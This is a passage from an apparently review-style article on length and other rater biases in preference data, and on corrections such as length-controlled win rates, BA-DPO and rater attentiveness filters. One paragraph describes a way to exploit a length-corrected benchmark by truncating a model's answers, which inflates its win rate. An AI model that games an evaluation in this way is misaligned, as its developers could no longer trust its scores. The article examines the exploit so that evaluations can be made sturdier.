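The correction made scores much harder to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. With length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Since people on Chatbot Arena also favour longer responses, the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's ratings favoured length more than theirs did, not that people were wrong to favour it.

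The regression has no measure of content, so it can't separate the effect of padding from the effect of a fuller answer. An older version of GPT-4 had a corrected win rate of 21.6% when told to be concise, 30.2% with no instruction about length and 33.8% when told to give detail. The extra detail may have made its answers better, or the correction may have removed only part of the effect of length.

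Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the correction. They cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length, which raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced this to 12.2%. A regression on human votes can make the same error if the short answers are also the bad ones.

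### Adjusting the training

BA-DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues developed, makes the correction while training a language model. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from a reference model and gives each response an implicit reward,

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model would write response $y$. The constant $\beta$ is a training setting, unrelated to the attribute weights. Training raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's. If $u$ is the difference between them, the quantity to minimise is $\log(1+e^{-u})$, averaged over the votes.

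BA-DPO adds a bias term for an attribute that the developer names in advance, such as length:

$$\text{loss} = \log\!\left(1+e^{-(u+b)}\right).$$

For a rater with bias $\theta_k$, $b$ equals $\theta_k$ if the long response won, $-\theta_k$ if it lost, and zero if neither response counts as long. The developer estimates the biases along with the language model and discards the biases afterwards.

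The bias term changes how strongly each vote pulls on the model. At the start of training, when $u$ is zero, every vote in ordinary DPO has a pull of 0.5. With a bias of 0.8, a vote for the longer response has a pull of 0.31 and a vote for the shorter one 0.69. If the longer response wins 73 votes out of 100, the net pull towards it falls from 23 to about 4.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this on the MultiPref votes with models of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table also includes R-DPO and SamPO, two earlier corrections designed only for length. The "gap" is how many percentage points better the trained model predicts raters' votes on new pairs that differ in length than on other pairs.

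| Training method | Small model: tokens | Small model: gap | Larger model: tokens | Larger model: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for all raters | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, a bias for each rater | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused. R-DPO removed more, but Ferrara and colleagues think it overcorrected, because the negative gap suggests the model had learned to prefer short responses. A gap of zero isn't necessarily ideal, because a long and a short response may differ more in content than two responses of similar length, which would make votes between them easier to predict even without a bias.

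The effect on quality is less clear. A reward model scored the small model's answers about the same after BA-DPO (−0.66 or −0.78, depending on the version) as after DPO (−0.66). The larger model's answers scored lower after BA-DPO (6.1) than after DPO (6.5). But the reward model ranked the larger model's answers almost exactly by length, so the lower score may only mean that they were shorter.

The test with simulated raters gives better evidence. These raters favoured responses signed with certain kinds of name, and the judge scored the responses with the signatures removed. DPO raised the share of signatures with a woman's name from about 50% to 96%. BA-DPO brought it back to 49–55%, with no clear loss in judged quality.

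Votes can't separate a bias shared by all raters from real value, so Ferrara and colleagues had to choose how much of the preference for length to keep. By default, BA-DPO is designed to leave the model as inclined towards long responses as the reference model was. The reference model isn't neutral, though, because the researchers had already trained it on the responses that most raters chose. They call the choice of starting point a normative decision.

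Estimating a separate bias for each rater made little difference to the trained model. The model has no information about who cast each vote, so it can reflect only the bias that raters share. The separate estimates could still help identify raters who prioritize length. If a rater always chooses the longer response, the estimated bias keeps growing until that rater's votes have almost no influence, which is reasonable because they contain almost no information about quality.

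### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

BA-DPO corrects only the attributes that the developer names. When Ferrara and colleagues named one of two biases in the simulated data, the other remained. At its published strength, R-DPO shortened the small model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown from 62% under DPO to 70%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) describes this as a general problem. A penalty on length made a model's answers shorter but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. This is unsurprising if raters use several visible signs of quality, because once length no longer earns a reward, a confident tone may be the next easiest way to earn one.

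Lamparth also proves that tests on existing responses can give the same scores to a successful correction, one that shifts the bias to another attribute, and one that goes too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Training changes what the model writes, so its new responses may differ from the ones in the test. Developers therefore need to check the trained model's responses for accuracy and tone as well as length.

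### Discounting careless raters and noisy prompts

Other corrections target inattention, and they work best if inattentive raters choose at random. Suppose 30% of votes are inattentive and attentive raters pick the accurate response 88% of the time. If the inattentive votes are random, the accurate response wins 77% of the time. If they always go to the longer response, the accurate one wins 92% of the time when it is longer and 62% when it is shorter. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average is again 77%. Collecting more votes would average out the random choices but not the preference for length.

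*Users as Annotators* assumes coin flips. If a fully attentive user would choose response A with probability $p$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac12 + \eta\left(p-\frac12\right).$$

To estimate a user's attentiveness, $\eta$, the developer generates the two responses with models of unequal strength. If fully attentive users choose the stronger model's response 74% of the time, a user with $\eta = 0.2$ will choose it only 55% of the time. The developer can then drop the votes of the least attentive users.

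The researchers tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points in the four main settings. It made no difference when both responses came from the same model, since attentive users then had no stronger model to favour. The simulated inattentive users chose responses at random, so these results don't show what happens when real users take shortcuts.

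A user who always picks the longer response could easily pass this filter. If the stronger model writes the longer response in 80% of pairs, this user will choose the stronger model 80% of the time and look fully attentive. If the weaker model writes the longer response that often, the user will choose the stronger model only 20% of the time and look careless. A consistency check like the one Ghafouri and colleagues used to remove raters would also miss this user, who never contradicts an earlier choice. *Users as Annotators* acknowledges that attention may fall when responses are long and suggests letting attentiveness vary between comparisons.

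Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, instead let noise vary between prompts. Their method also uses how strongly the rater preferred the winner. With $u$ again the difference in implicit reward, the loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+e^{-(u-m)/q}\right),$$

where $q$ is the prompt's noise scale (larger for noisier choices), and the margin $m$ is larger when the rater called the winner "much better" than when they called it "slightly better".

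Most prompts have only one pair of responses, which is too little to estimate a separate scale for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure how far each model's reward differences on the remaining prompts exceed or fall short of the margins. A small network then learns to predict $q$ from the prompt, within a range of 0.5 to 2.

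The fitted scale may not measure raters' noise, because it also reflects the auxiliary models' errors. Response length can also distort it. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a prompt whose responses vary more in length can get a larger scale even if raters are no more consistent on it than on other prompts. Dividing each response's reward by its token count removes this distortion.

With that change, an 8-billion-parameter model beat one trained with ordinary DPO on 65% of 800 prompts, and its answers were about 4% shorter. When the researchers fixed the scale at 1 for every prompt, the win rate was 57%, so the learned scale accounts for a little over half of the gain. However, the judge was another reward model, and people might not have agreed with it.

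Changing the scale alters how much a comparison counts, but not which response it favours. If raters choose the longer response on every hard prompt, the auxiliary models can learn to predict those votes, and the method may treat the prompts as having little noise. When the reward difference equals the margin, a vote with a scale of 0.5 has four times the influence of one with a scale of 2. The correction could therefore increase the influence of length-based votes.

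### Changing the rating task

If raters never took in the content of the responses, developers need to collect new judgements. Fact-checks can help raters who read an error without recognising it. Other changes to the task are meant to direct raters' attention or reduce how much they have to read.

Raters can score each attribute separately instead of giving one overall verdict. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers who scored documents against detailed criteria gave the better document the higher score 54.2% of the time, while lawyers who compared pairs chose it 66.9% of the time. The two documents got equal scores on about three quarters of individual criteria. But about two thirds of the pairwise method's improvement over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, the better document would have won about 56% of comparisons, close to the 54.2% for separate criteria.

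Asking about each criterion separately doesn't guarantee that raters will judge each one independently, either. Under the halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences the score on each criterion. Hosking and colleagues saw something similar when crowdworkers reported more factual errors in texts whose only flaw was irrelevance.

**Matched pairs.** Raters can't choose by length if both responses are equally long. In *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) tested matching by asking 1,432 Australians to choose between health states described by five attributes, such as mobility and pain. In some versions of the survey, two of the five attributes were the same for both options. An estimated 22–28% of people used all five attributes without this matching, and 28–54% did with it.

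The size of the gain depended heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs. The share of raters who seemed to ignore every attribute also rose in three of the four comparisons. These estimates come from a latent class model with one common weight per attribute, so they may overstate non-attendance.

Developers could generate several model responses to each prompt and pair those of similar length and layout, so that raters would have to choose on some other basis. But developers couldn't learn from these votes how long people want responses to be, so they would need a separate set of pairs for that.

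**Segmented texts.** *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that splits each response into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar ones, with the original text alongside. In the study, 160 people judged ten pairs from HH-RLHF, half with this interface and half with an ordinary one. They agreed with the dataset's original choices 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one. The gain was 6.4 points among people who were not always certain of their choices. Each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average with the new interface.

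Agreement with the original raters is a limited measure of quality because they may have taken shortcuts too. Shi and colleagues also left out pairs that differed by more than 30 words, so the study doesn't show whether segmenting reduces the influence of length. A longer response would still produce a longer list of claims. Shi and colleagues say the interface is unsuitable for judging tone or style, which depend on the text as a whole.

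**Required reasons.** In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters highlight passages they like and dislike and give reasons before choosing a response. This makes it harder to choose without reading anything, although a rater could still highlight only the opening lines. The instructions also tell raters to declare ties very rarely, which could hide comparisons they found too hard.

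*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that raters for the Community Alignment dataset had to give written reasons for 28% of judgements, and that more than 350 raters were removed for failing several quality checks. One check showed raters a single relevant response among several on unrelated subjects. This would catch raters who click at random, but not those who read only the first sentence of each response.

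Raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had to justify every choice and mostly rejected padded answers. The study had no comparison group without justifications, so the requirement may not have been the cause. Asking for reasons can introduce a bias if only some ratings require them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) notes that people in surveys tend to avoid answers that lead to more work. If only "much better" required an explanation, raters might choose "slightly better" to save time.

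*Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests asking raters comprehension questions about the later part of a response, because they skip more text towards the end. These questions would probably help only a little with responses as short as the ones in that study, but they could help much more with long documents.

Raters should answer these questions after they vote, and the questions should cover parts of the text that raters can't predict. Otherwise, raters will search for the answers instead of reading. A rater who answers correctly may still have voted based on length. To test whether the questions improve votes, researchers could give them to a random half of the raters and insert errors late in some responses.
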